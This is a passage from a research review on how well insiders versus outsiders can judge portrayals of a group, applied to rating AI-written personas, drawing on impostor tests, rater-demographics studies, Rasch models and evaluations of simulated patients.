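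The statements did contain clues. One statistical model, trained on their wording, classified about 70% of them correctly. For a judge with no bias toward either answer, that corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.05, higher than the blind judges achieved with the street accounts. A later version that used a small language model did better. Several other statistical methods did no better than chance, so the differences were probably subtle. The successful model had an advantage over the readers because it was trained on examples whose origin the researchers knew. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same task in 2024, it accepted even more of the statements as genuine than the human readers did.

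These results are compatible with Ahler and Sood's finding that Americans greatly overestimate how many Republicans are rich and how many Democrats are gay. Such errors need not make impersonations of the other party's supporters easy to spot, because a writer can explain why someone votes Republican without knowing what share of Republicans earn over $250,000. Readers also rated the fake statements as no more or less partisan than the real ones, so on average the pretenders did not exaggerate.

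### Agreement with imitated arguments

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked people how far they agreed with arguments, not whether the arguments were genuine. British people on both sides of three disputes (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism) wrote three arguments for their own side and three for the other. Other people, who did not know who had written the arguments, rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. An argument written by an opponent passed if supporters of the position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments from their own side. Pass rates ranged from 54% for vaccination to 71% for veganism.

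The rates at which imitations passed are difficult to judge without knowing how many genuine arguments would have passed, so the average ratings are more informative. In all six comparisons, supporters agreed slightly less with the imitations than with the genuine arguments. The gap was only 0.03 points when vegans argued as non-vegans, and 0.75 points when opponents of vaccination argued as its supporters.

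Agreement is also a poor sign of recognition. In Brand and colleagues' data, non-vegans agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism (4.55) than with arguments against it (4.49), though they presumably did not think that fellow non-vegans had written the arguments for it. The researchers had also removed some clues that a judge might have used. They put all arguments into the first person and cut sarcastic remarks about the other side, so that "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became a plain statement of belief. These edits were necessary to measure agreement fairly, but the study therefore cannot show whether readers would have spotted the writers from their original wording.

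The theory of interactional expertise suggests that people who often talk to their opponents should imitate them better. Brand and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the three disputes. However, they relied on people's own reports of how often they had such discussions, and arguing about vaccines every few weeks involves much less contact than Collins had in his years among physicists.

EconLog (2013) describes a similar experiment from 1972, in which Robyn Dawes and colleagues asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical "hawk" or "dove" would endorse. Each side then judged 40 statements written by opponents and 40 written by its own members. Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' statements as too extreme, and 11 of those by fellow hawks. Doves rejected nine of the hawks' statements and eight of those by other doves. Students therefore found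 only somewhat more exaggeration in their opponents' statements than in their own side's, and hawks accounted for most of the difference.

Mike Yeomans reached a more negative conclusion in *The Straw Man Effect*. According to Experimental History's summary, people did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Barack Obama's health care law. One possible reason is that Yeomans asked for lists of arguments, whereas the party supporters wrote whole statements. But Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and found much better imitations, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. The topic may matter more, since an imitator can get more wrong about a complicated law than about whether to eat meat.

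### Practical and public knowledge

The most plausible reason the street and party experiments conflict is that they tested different kinds of knowledge. Americans hear the usual reasons for supporting either party almost every day, from politicians, journalists and relatives. A Democrat imitating a Republican can repeat them, and a Republican reader knows few that the Democrat has not heard. Blind people, however, learn to find a crossing and walk straight across it by doing it, and they seldom have reason to explain it to sighted people. Sighted impostors therefore leave out details that sighted judges don't know to look for.

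A test with acquaintances supports this explanation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, describe an earlier study in which an AI model used a decade of one person's private messages to imitate them. Acquaintances and strangers ranked possible replies by how likely the real person was to have written them. The imitations were far more successful with strangers than with acquaintances, who knew things about the person that were not public.

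Wellyanto and colleagues ran an experiment that kept judges from using most of that private knowledge. Groups of three people who knew one another chatted by text, with one imitating another and the third trying to tell them apart. They had to discuss an invented emergency, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize money if they asked personal questions. The judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 games, which is too small a sample to distinguish guessing from a modest ability. Judges who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, which was not the case for the readers of party statements.

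Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving the same judges both kinds of text. Researchers could ask blind people to write about their opinions of guide dogs as well as how they cross a street, or ask party supporters what happens at a local party meeting. If the explanation is right, insiders should judge the practical accounts better than the opinions. Still, the street and party results could differ for other reasons, including the judges' ages and the blind judges having heard accounts that began as speech.

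For the designer, the distinction suggests that a blind rater can check a persona's practical methods more usefully than its stated feelings. In the oven reply, the simulated woman says she would feel nervous about a touchscreen. Many people could write that, and a blind rater has little to test it against except her own feelings. If the persona described how she sets the temperature on her current oven, a blind rater could tell whether the method would work.

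### The length of the text

Length could also have made the street accounts easier to judge. The genuine descriptions of crossing a street blind averaged 338 words, and the sighted imitations averaged 184. If the lengths followed bell curves, a judge who ignored the content and called the longer accounts genuine could have achieved a $d'$ of at least 1.5, well above that of any of the three groups. Some of the judges' success may therefore have come from noticing that the genuine accounts were longer.

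Length does not easily explain why blind judges did better than sighted ones, because everyone read the same accounts, and blind judges would have had to pay more attention to length than the others did. Among the accounts of crossing while sighted, the genuine ones averaged 85 words and the imitations 77. That difference is too small to help judges much, yet sighted judges still had a $d'$ of 0.67. Those accounts were also shorter than the party statements, so a lack of text does not by itself explain why readers of the party statements failed.

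Length is still a problem when applying these results to AI personas. In the experiment, the people who knew the most also wrote the most, but a language model can write 338 words about crossing a street as easily as 184. A rater who has learned to associate length with experience will be more likely to believe the longer version.

### Whether judges may ask questions

Insiders can have an advantage without asking questions. Arsal and colleagues' judges could not ask any, and the insiders among them still did better than the outsiders. Collins and Evans's judges could ask whatever they liked, typically six to eight questions, and follow up on a suspicious answer. The readers of the party statements could not, which might be why they failed.

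Judges can fail to detect an impostor even when they have unlimited time to ask questions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 games in which a judge questioned a woman and a man who was pretending to be one. The games had no time limit and lasted 24 minutes on average. The judges were right in 16 of them, or 43%, which is no better than chance. About half the judges were women, but the paper does not report whether they did better than the men. In another 37 games, judges questioned a person and the language model GPT-4-Turbo, and they identified the machine in 36. So questioning does expose an impostor who is different enough. That model dates from 2023, though, and the paper cites later experiments, with limits of five and 15 minutes, in which judges identified newer models less than half the time.

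Judges may also need practice at detecting impostors. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) studied pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 who played a cooperative chat game in which AI players posed as them and their classmates. It found that the pupils became more accurate with repeated exposure, even though the impostors became more convincing.

Questions probably help most when the judge knows something that the impostor does not and can think of a way to ask about it. In the games between men and women, both sides already knew a lot about each other. A sighted colleague interviewing the simulated woman about the oven might ask whether the touchscreen made her nervous, and she would say yes. A blind rater might ask how she would find the right part of the screen without setting something off by accident.

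## How much does a verdict depend on who the raters are?

The oven reply could get a different score if the designer replaced some of the six colleagues with blind people, who might ask the simulated woman a question that would not occur to a sighted colleague. The most detailed measurements of how much the choice of raters matters come from a related task, judging whether a text is toxic, offensive or unsafe. These studies show how much groups of raters differ, but usually not which group is right. Neither group is mistaken if a comment offends Black readers and not White ones, whereas a persona can portray blind women accurately or inaccurately.

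### One conversation, two majorities

Researchers usually collect only a few ratings of each text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended five per comment as the best balance between cost and accuracy. Five raters are too few to compare demographic groups, and the paper warned that no combined label would hold for every group.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. In each, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable reply. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it contained misinformation or could lead to serious harm. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question.

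In-house safety experts also judged the conversations, and their verdict differed from that of the majority of the 104 raters in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. Disagreement would probably be less common in everyday conversations, because the researchers chose a set in which about half already had an "unsafe" label. The experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may simply have applied them more strictly.

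Groups of ordinary raters can differ just as sharply over a single text. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person gets back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. If these percentages held in the wider population, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five Black raters would call the reply unsafe 84% of the time, compared with 25% for a panel of five White raters.

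The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations chance alone would produce a few gaps this wide. The history of lynching in the United States makes it plausible that this gap is real, but the example does not show how often real gaps occur.

### How much do demographics explain?

Across all conversations, group differences were much smaller. Homan and colleagues analysed about 100,000 verdicts by 252 raters in the United States and India. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, though some combinations of the two did. East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

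The same analysis does not show clearly how much demographics matter. A statistical model based only on which rater had judged which conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in verdicts. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The increase could be small even if demographics matter, because the first model already included a separate adjustment for each rater, and those adjustments absorb any stable difference between groups. When the researchers left out these adjustments, the added characteristics accounted for 28% of the variation. But that figure includes the phase of data collection, which made the largest difference, so it does not measure the effect of demographics alone.

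*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly how much groups matter by comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them. It used the ratings of the 350 conversations and a scale on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.19 among men, 0.16 among women, and 0.18 between men and women. It was 0.19 among Black raters and 0.18 between Black raters and everyone else. Two people from the same group therefore disagreed almost as much as two people from different groups.

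The pattern was similar when 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. By one measure, North Americans agreed more with one another (0.14) than with people elsewhere (0.11). Other measures gave much higher values, so the gap between these two figures is more informative than how low they are.

Later work also suggests that a rater's demographic group only weakly predicts their judgements. Two 2025 studies, one by Orlikowski and colleagues and one by Sorensen and colleagues, found that people's past ratings or their values predict their judgements better than demographic labels do (cited in Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Demographic*).

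These findings are compatible with the large gap over the lynching conversation. A rater's characteristic can make little difference on average but a large difference for the few texts that touch on it. Blind and sighted raters might give nearly the same scores to a persona's opinions about television and very different scores to its account of using an oven. A designer who tested only the overall difference between the two groups could miss the most important disagreements and conclude that it doesn't matter who the raters are.

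Language models used as raters also match some groups' ratings better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared the ratings with those of 971 people. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions scored on average 0.047 lower for Black raters than for White raters, compared with 0.089 lower for models without that training.

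The researchers then told the models to simulate a rater from a particular group. On the whole, this moved the models' answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. A model told to rate as a blind person may therefore be a poor substitute for a blind rater.

### Same nationality, different country

Raters who identify with the same group can also disagree because they live in different places. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used language models to generate thousands of possible stereotypes about nationalities, each pairing a group with an attribute. Three people living in the region concerned judged whether each stereotype was a common belief in society, regardless of whether they held it themselves. Three others, who identified with the region but lived in North America, answered the same question.

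The researchers counted how many stereotypes at least two of the three raters in each place recognised. Across the seven regions they compared, at least 10% of the stereotypes met this standard only among raters in North America, and at least 10% met it among both local raters and those in North America. All three raters in North America recognised the stereotype that Sri Lankans are good at cricket, but none of the three local raters did. The local raters may have considered it a fact, because the instructions told them not to count facts as stereotypes. Only local raters recognised some other stereotypes, such as that Danes love music.

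With three raters on each side, much of this disagreement could be luck. Suppose every rater, wherever they live, has a 70% chance of recognising a certain stereotype. The chance that at least two of three do so is

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784,$$

so the stereotype would pass in North America and fail in the region with probability $0.784 \times 0.216 = 0.17$. Chance could therefore produce more than the reported minimum of 10% even if there were no real difference between the two places. The unanimous splits are more convincing, but the study does not settle how large the real difference is.

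It also does not compare insiders with outsiders in the usual sense, because both sets of raters identified with the region. If a designer wants to know whether a simulated Indian shopper relies on stereotypes, raters in Mumbai and Indian raters in Chicago may give different answers, so advice to ask an insider is incomplete unless it specifies which insiders.

### Predicting a group's judgement

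Outsiders can predict how members of a group would judge a portrayal instead of giving their own reaction. For example, the designer could ask the sighted colleagues what percentage of blind women would find the oven reply realistic. This is group-judgement prediction, and it is useful in research because researchers can check the predictions by asking members of the group directly.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested such predictions with 120 online comments. (This Amin is not the one who led the review of design personas.) About 54 women and 54 men gave their own ratings of each comment, and predictions for each group were compared with the share of its raters who called the comment toxic. This share is much less precise for the third target group, non-binary people, because only about 15 of them rated each comment. If non-binary people were evenly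 split over a comment, the share among 15 raters would typically be off by 13 percentage points.

Different people, who had not seen the direct ratings, then predicted what percentage of a target group would rate a comment as toxic, choosing from bands such as 41–50%. Some made predictions about their own group and others about a different group.

When people predicted whether a group would call a comment toxic, outsiders made larger errors than members of that group. The difference was clearest when women predicted men's judgements and weaker when men predicted women's. Standpoint theory would suggest the opposite asymmetry. But each comment had only around eight predictors, and predicting whether men would call a comment toxic is a narrow test of whether women understand them.

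Predictors also tended to underestimate how many members of the target group would find a comment toxic. A panel of outsiders might likewise underestimate a group's objections to a portrayal, although nobody in this study rated portrayals.

The researchers gave language models the same task. For all three target groups, a single estimate from one of three OpenAI models was closer to the criterion than a single human prediction. One model estimate predicted women's judgements about as accurately as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

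That sounds more impressive than it is, because a few yes-or-no ratings are a very rough guide to a percentage. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. The average of $k$ randomly chosen women's ratings has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{k},$$

which is 0.048 for five women. Taking the square root gives a typical miss of 22 percentage points. The miss would be smaller for comments on which nearly all women agree, and the study's result is an average over all kinds of comments. Still, a model that matches five ratings has not learned exactly what women think.

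A model's errors can also be small even if its predictions capture none of the differences between groups. If men and women mostly agree, a good guess about people in general will be close for both. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether predictions reflected which comments the groups disagreed about. For each comment, they subtracted one group's predicted percentage from the other's, then correlated this difference with the real one.

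| Groups compared | People predicting their own group | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and non-binary people | 0.31 | Most clearly lower, several between 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | The best reached 0.34 |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.08 | None reliably above zero |

People were clearly better than most models at predicting differences between men and non-binary people, which the researchers attribute to models having less text about non-binary people to learn from. People and the best models did about equally well on differences between women and men. Women and non-binary people agreed so closely that there was little difference to predict. Even the better correlations are modest, since 0.31 corresponds to about 10% of the variation in the real differences. They are low partly because the measure of the real differences is noisy, particularly for non-binary people.

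Outsiders predicted the differences between women and men at least as well as insiders did (correlations of 0.35 and 0.27). This is consistent with their larger errors on the percentages themselves, since predictions can be in the right order and still all be too low. Such predictions could help a designer choose the best of ten personas, but not estimate how many blind women would object.

Thinking longer did not reliably improve the models' predictions. One model reasoned that a comment calling men trash did not target non-binary people, and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did. The model had applied a rule about whom the comment insulted instead of estimating how people would react. A human outsider could make the same mistake by working out what blind women ought to find realistic.

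### Why more outsiders may not help

Amin and colleagues give a formula for how the error of a panel depends on its size. Let the bias be the average amount by which predictors of a certain kind are too high or too low, $V$ the variance of their predictions around that average, $\gamma$ the correlation between different people's remaining errors, and $k$ the number of people. The expected squared error of the panel's average is then

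$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

A larger panel shrinks only the last term. The shared bias remains, and so does the middle term, because people with the same background may misjudge a particular item together, for example if they have all seen the same television series about a blind detective. In the study, averaging several people's predictions was much more accurate than using one, but adding more people soon improved accuracy only a little, as the formula predicts.

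Suppose the designer's sighted colleagues each estimate the share of blind women who would find the oven reply realistic, and their estimates average 15 percentage points too high. Blind raters' estimates average 5 points too high. In both groups, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $V = 0.04$, so individual estimates typically vary by 20 points. All these figures are invented.

| Number of raters | Error with sighted raters (bias 0.15) | Error with blind raters (bias 0.05) |
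|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0425 |
| 2 | 0.0465 | 0.0265 |
| 6 | 0.0358 | 0.0158 |
| 100 | 0.0308 | 0.0108 |
| Unlimited | 0.0305 | 0.0105 |

However many sighted raters the designer adds, their error never falls below

$$0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.0305.$$

Two blind raters already reach

$$0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.04 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{2} = 0.0265.$$

The margin is small, since these errors correspond to typical misses of about 17 and 16 percentage points. Insiders are not always more accurate, since one blind rater, with an error of 0.0425, does slightly worse than three sighted ones, whose error is 0.0412. The result depends on the size of the bias, which the designer cannot know without asking blind women.

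Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders' bias is often large because two mistakes push in the same direction. An outsider may picture the wrong members of the group and may also apply their own standards to them. Suppose the sighted colleagues' 15 points consist of 10 from thinking mainly of blind people who dislike technology and 5 from projecting their own unease about touchscreens. Separately, these mistakes would contribute $0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0125$ to the squared error. Together they contribute

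$$(0.10 + 0.05)^2 = 0.0225,$$

nearly twice as much. Had one mistake made the estimates too high and the other too low, they would have partly cancelled out. The larger errors of outsiders in the study fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the two mistakes separately, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Agreement among outsiders, disagreement among insiders

The formula also shows how much accuracy a panel can lose while its members agree more closely. Their visible disagreement depends only on $(1-\gamma)V$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the example, the variance among the sighted raters' estimates falls from 0.032 to 0.008, and they seem to agree much better. But with six raters, the error rises from 0.0358 to

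$$0.0225 + 0.8 \times 0.04 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.04}{6} = 0.0558.$$

A researcher who chose between two panels by how closely their raters agreed could easily pick the worse one if it consisted of six colleagues who had discussed the persona before scoring it.

In the chatbot ratings, White men agreed more with one another (an agreement score of 0.22) than with everyone else (0.17). Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to a shared leaning towards "safe", which White men answered nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The score is designed to correct for lopsided answers, so the leaning may not fully explain the difference. White men's closer agreement also does not show that they were better at recognising unsafe replies.

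The pattern was reversed among Asian women, who agreed less with one another (0.07) than with everyone else (0.13). This may be because the category is too broad, since East Asian and South Asian women leaned in opposite directions in the larger analysis by Homan and colleagues. The 0.07 figure comes from only nine women, but it shows the risk of recruiting one or two members of a group to speak for all of it.

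The same risk exists in the oven example if blind women's experiences differ widely. Someone who has just lost her sight and someone blind from birth might give very different estimates of what blind women would think. Suppose $V$ is 0.12 among the blind raters, three times as high as before, while everything else stays the same. The error of two blind raters is then

$$0.0025 + 0.2 \times 0.12 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.12}{2} = 0.0745,$$

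which is worse than the error of a single sighted rater. The designer would need 25 blind raters to do better than an unlimited number of sighted ones.

Asking blind women only for their own verdict may be more efficient. If they are evenly divided over whether the reply is realistic, each answer has a variance of 0.25. A random sample has no bias and the women's errors are independent, so nine women would have an expected error of $0.25 / 9 = 0.028$, below the sighted panel's limit of 0.0305. Nine friends of one blind acquaintance would not be a random sample, and their errors might well be correlated.

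### Separating strict raters from poor portrayals

Some raters are stricter than others, regardless of what they know. One may rarely give a 5, while another gives it to anything that reads smoothly. If the strict rater happens to judge most of the good personas, those personas' average scores will be too low. This is a general leaning, like the response bias in impostor tests, and researchers can correct for it if the raters judge enough of the same items.

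Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, are one way to do this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with four components to analyse ratings of hate speech. Applied to personas, it would concern the odds that a rater gives a score of $k$ rather than the next lower score:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta$ is how realistic the persona seems across raters, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score highly on the question, and $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, or tendency to give low scores. $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of that step on the scale.

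Suppose a persona has $\theta = 1$, and $\delta$ and $\tau_4$ are both zero. For a lenient rater with $\alpha = -1$, the logarithm of the odds is 2, so if the rater is choosing between 3 and 4, the probability of a 4 is

$$\frac{e^2}{1 + e^2} = 0.88.$$

For a strict rater with $\alpha = 1$, the logarithm is 0 and the probability is 0.50. A 3 from the strict rater and a 4 from the lenient one may therefore reflect the same persona quality. The model estimates each rater's severity from all the scores they gave and adjusts for it when estimating $\theta$.

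Sachdeva and Boudol applied this method to 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. They had nine language models answer the same questions about some of the comments. The models ranked these comments much as the human raters did, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of scores. But the models differed from people in how severely they rated the comments and in how they used the answer options.

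On a working scale, each higher answer requires a more hateful comment than the one below it. For the models' answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated steps were out of order, so the five options did not work as five increasing levels. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (0.76, where 1 is complete agreement), so a researcher who checked only agreement would have missed the problem. Human raters' answers to the genocide question had shown the same fault, and the collection's creators had already reduced that question to two options because of it.

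A Rasch model can correct for differences in severity between raters, but not for an error they all share. Adding the same number $c$ to every persona's $\theta$ and every rater's $\alpha$ changes nothing, because

$$(\theta + c) - (\alpha + c) = \theta - \alpha.$$

Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the personas are realistic or the whole panel is lenient. They also cannot detect a false belief about blind people that all the raters hold.

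The method becomes more useful if blind and sighted people rate the same personas. If the blind raters are simply stricter, they will mark down every persona to a similar degree, and their severity scores will account for the difference. But they might mark down only the personas who put tactile stickers on a touchscreen whose layout changes. A single severity score per rater could not account for that pattern, and the poor fit would show the designer which personas to check with other blind people.

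## What have people found when rating AI portrayals?

Published ratings of AI-written personas are mostly favourable. But the raters have usually been outsiders, and few studies have compared the personas with evidence about real people. Hardly any have asked insiders and outsiders to rate the same texts.

### Believable, informative and slightly stereotyped

In *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Four user experience specialists on the research team divided the personas among themselves and rated them from 1 to 7. Five public health professionals then rated 30 of the personas without knowing that a computer had written them.

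Both groups found the personas believable, consistent and informative, and their ratings of believability did not clearly differ. The professionals found the personas more stereotyped, less positive and harder to relate to than the team did, but their average rating for stereotyping was 2.98, below the scale's midpoint of 4.

The professionals' comments point out problems that don't show up in the average ratings. A rehabilitation counsellor with more than 20 years' experience noticed that two personas supposedly addicted to opioids seemed to be addicted to benzodiazepines, a different type of drug that doctors often prescribe for anxiety. She also doubted the personas of teachers and social workers with shopping addictions, because people in those jobs usually struggle to make ends meet.

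The difference in stereotyping scores is harder to interpret. A pharmacist gave five personas high stereotyping scores because they read like fiction, which is a different complaint from stereotyping. The statistical tests also treated the ratings as independent, although they all came from nine people, so one strict professional could account for much of the gap.

The study judged the personas only by the professionals' opinions, and the researchers did not recruit anyone for having had an addiction. GPT-4 tended to give young personas social media addiction and older ones alcohol addiction. Salminen and colleagues thought this made sense but acknowledged that they had no figures to check it against.

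*The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) compared ten personas written by GPT-4o with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction, who wrote one each. Fifty-four laypeople rated all 20. They found the AI personas much more informative, consistent, clear and positive, and moderately more stereotypical. They found the two sets almost equally believable.

Equal believability is weak evidence of accuracy here, because all 20 characters were fictional and did not represent any particular group. The specialists' personas were also a modest standard, since half of the specialists had never written one before. The two sets also portrayed different kinds of people. The specialists' characters averaged 51 years old and included a firefighter and a ten-year-old boy, while GPT-4o's averaged 36 and all worked in technology, business or management.

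That sameness may have prompted some of the complaints about stereotyping. One rater recognised an AI persona because it repeated phrases from earlier ones, such as "Outside of her professional life". The designer's colleagues read only one reply about the oven, so they could not notice this kind of repetition.

The raters also disagreed about whether a stereotypical description suggests an AI or a real person. One thought an AI had written a persona of a man in his twenties who works in IT and builds computers, while admitting that such people are "very common in real life". Another thought an older character who gardened and feared technology might be based on a real person because the description was stereotypical.

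### When positivity counts as a strength

Both studies treated positivity as a good quality in a persona. This is reasonable if the alternative is a persona that blames people for their addiction, but it means a portrayal can also score higher by leaving out real difficulties.

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts as people who were blind, deaf or autistic, or had another disability. They compared 360 posts from each model with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves. The real posts often described serious difficulties and painful emotions. The models tended to tone these down or omit them, and produced idealised, uplifting stories.

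Reddit is an imperfect benchmark, since people may be more likely to post there when they are struggling and want support. But the comparison shows a problem with the rating scales. A rater following the instructions in the two persona studies would have scored the idealised posts highly for positivity, which would have counted in the models' favour.

### Real answers beside simulated ones

In a study from Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had seven models answer a sociologist's questions about Bangladeshi politics, religion and gender. The models answered as a man, a woman, a supporter of each main political party, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian and a Buddhist. People who identified with each description answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then rated model and human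 answers alike as good or bad, by majority vote.

The annotators marked about 87% of the human answers as good, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for the worst. The human answers also scored higher for credibility, at 6.21 out of 7 compared with 5.48 for GPT-5. They scored higher for all eight personas and on all six scales in the Persona Perception Scale, which include empathy and clarity.

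The reasons for the annotators' ratings are less clear. One question asked who founded Bangladesh and who declared its independence in 1971. A real supporter of the Awami League credited Sheikh Mujibur Rahman with both, and accused the rival party of distorting history to promote its own founder, Ziaur Rahman. GPT-5, answering as an Awami League supporter, made nearly the same historical claims without the accusation. The annotators marked the real supporter's answer good and GPT-5's bad. They may have marked GPT-5's answer down because it lacked the partisan anger a real supporter would show, or they may have preferred a more forceful answer.

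GPT-5's answer for the rival party contained a plainer error. The real supporter insisted that Ziaur Rahman was the true proclaimer of independence, but GPT-5 did not mention him and called the war a collective effort. The models' answers were also more cheerful than the human answers, with more words like "harmony" and fewer like "corruption". They averaged 5.99 on a scale of word happiness from 1 to 9, compared with 5.60 for the human answers.

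All three annotators came from Bangladesh, but the researchers did not match them to the personas. The eight groups were men, women, supporters of two parties and members of four religions, so each annotator was probably an outsider to at least five. They still preferred the real answers, which suggests that outsiders from the same country can notice some of what a simulation lacks. However, the paper does not say whether the annotators knew which answers came from people. If they did, that knowledge could have influenced their scores.

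### Simulated patients

Clinicians have often rated simulated patients because trainees practise on the simulations. These clinicians are usually immersed outsiders, since they know many patients but mostly see them in a consulting room.

In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) tested whether counsellors could identify the characteristics assigned to a simulated patient. Each of 18 professional and student counsellors had three ten-minute sessions with a simulated patient who misused alcohol, then picked the patient's characteristics from lists. They were right about gender 94% of the time (33% by chance) and about occupation 72% of the time (20% by chance). For age, ethnicity and personality type, their answers did not reliably match the assigned profile.

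The patients appeared as animated characters, so the counsellors could have recognised gender from the picture. The other results are uncertain because so few people took part. If 18 people guessed at random among five ethnicities, between three and four would be right on average, but a clear result would have required at least eight, so the study could have missed a modest ability to recognise ethnicity. Even if the counsellors could not recognise ethnicity at all, the portrayals could still be accurate, because a real patient might also talk about drinking for half an hour without revealing their ethnicity.

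The counsellors rated the changes in the simulated patient's state of mind, such as growing self-confidence, as fairly realistic, averaging 7.9 out of 10. In interviews, though, several said the patient was too willing to change, and one pointed out that real patients relapse much more often. The study used the assigned profile as its only criterion, so it could not show how much the simulated patients differed from real ones in this respect.

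Other clinicians have also given simulated patients good scores. In *TalkDep* (2025), two clinical psychologists gave 12 simulated people with depression an average score of 3.92 out of 5. In *DIPSY* (2026), which used the newer models GPT 5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, clinical psychologists gave average realism scores between 4.4 and 4.9.

*The Average Patient* (2026) argues that such evaluations test whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater but don't compare the simulated answers with real people's answers to the same questions. Its researchers made that comparison and found that the models' answers clustered around the severity of illness the prompt implied. A psychologist who reads a single transcript sees a coherent case and has no reason to object.

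A simulation can also score higher than the material it is meant to resemble. In *SSR* (2026), three raters trained in mental health judged the authenticity of dialogues on a nine-point scale without knowing their sources. In neutral conversations, the study's own method for simulating patients scored 6.09 and the reference dialogues scored 5.74. The raters must have been responding to something other than resemblance to the reference dialogues, perhaps richer detail, since no simulation could resemble those dialogues more closely than they resemble themselves.

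*PSI-Bench* (2026) compared seven models' simulated patients with real conversations involving people with depression, rather than relying on raters' impressions. Smaller models sometimes communicated more like the real patients than larger ones did, so the most capable model may not simulate patients most accurately.

Some rating forms now cover stereotyping explicitly. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) has raters judge whether a simulated patient's language, relationships and beliefs are plausible for the patient's culture "without appearing forced or stereotyped". A rater from another culture can say whether the patient seems stereotyped, but may not know whether the beliefs are common in that patient's culture.

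### What members of a group object to

Disabled people have described how AI systems portray them, but mostly in interviews and focus groups. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, one participant had asked ChatGPT about blind people and got what the participant called myths, such as that they have "stronger other senses" and "need to be taken care of". The simulated woman in the oven example comes close to both, because she relies on her other senses and would ask her daughter to set the timer. Six sighted colleagues gave her 4.5 out of 5 for realism.

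*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites similar complaints from earlier research. In one study, disabled people in focus groups found language models' output subtly offensive and reductive. Another study reported a complaint that image generators "only care to show us the wheelchair".

People sometimes see truth in stereotypes about their own group. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), 11 autistic adults saw how a model's advice changed when it was told that the user was autistic. They noticed assumptions behind the changes, such as that autistic people lack social competence or fear new things. Some admitted that the stereotypes sometimes seemed true.

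An insider may also find a portrayal demeaning even if it is accurate for many people. A blind woman who would ask her daughter to set the timer could still resent a persona whose only solution is to ask for help. Interviews can reveal such objections, but a handful of participants cannot show how common the portrayed behaviour is. Nobody seems to have asked disabled people and outsiders to rate the same AI portrayals of disability, so it is unclear how many of these problems outsiders would have noticed.

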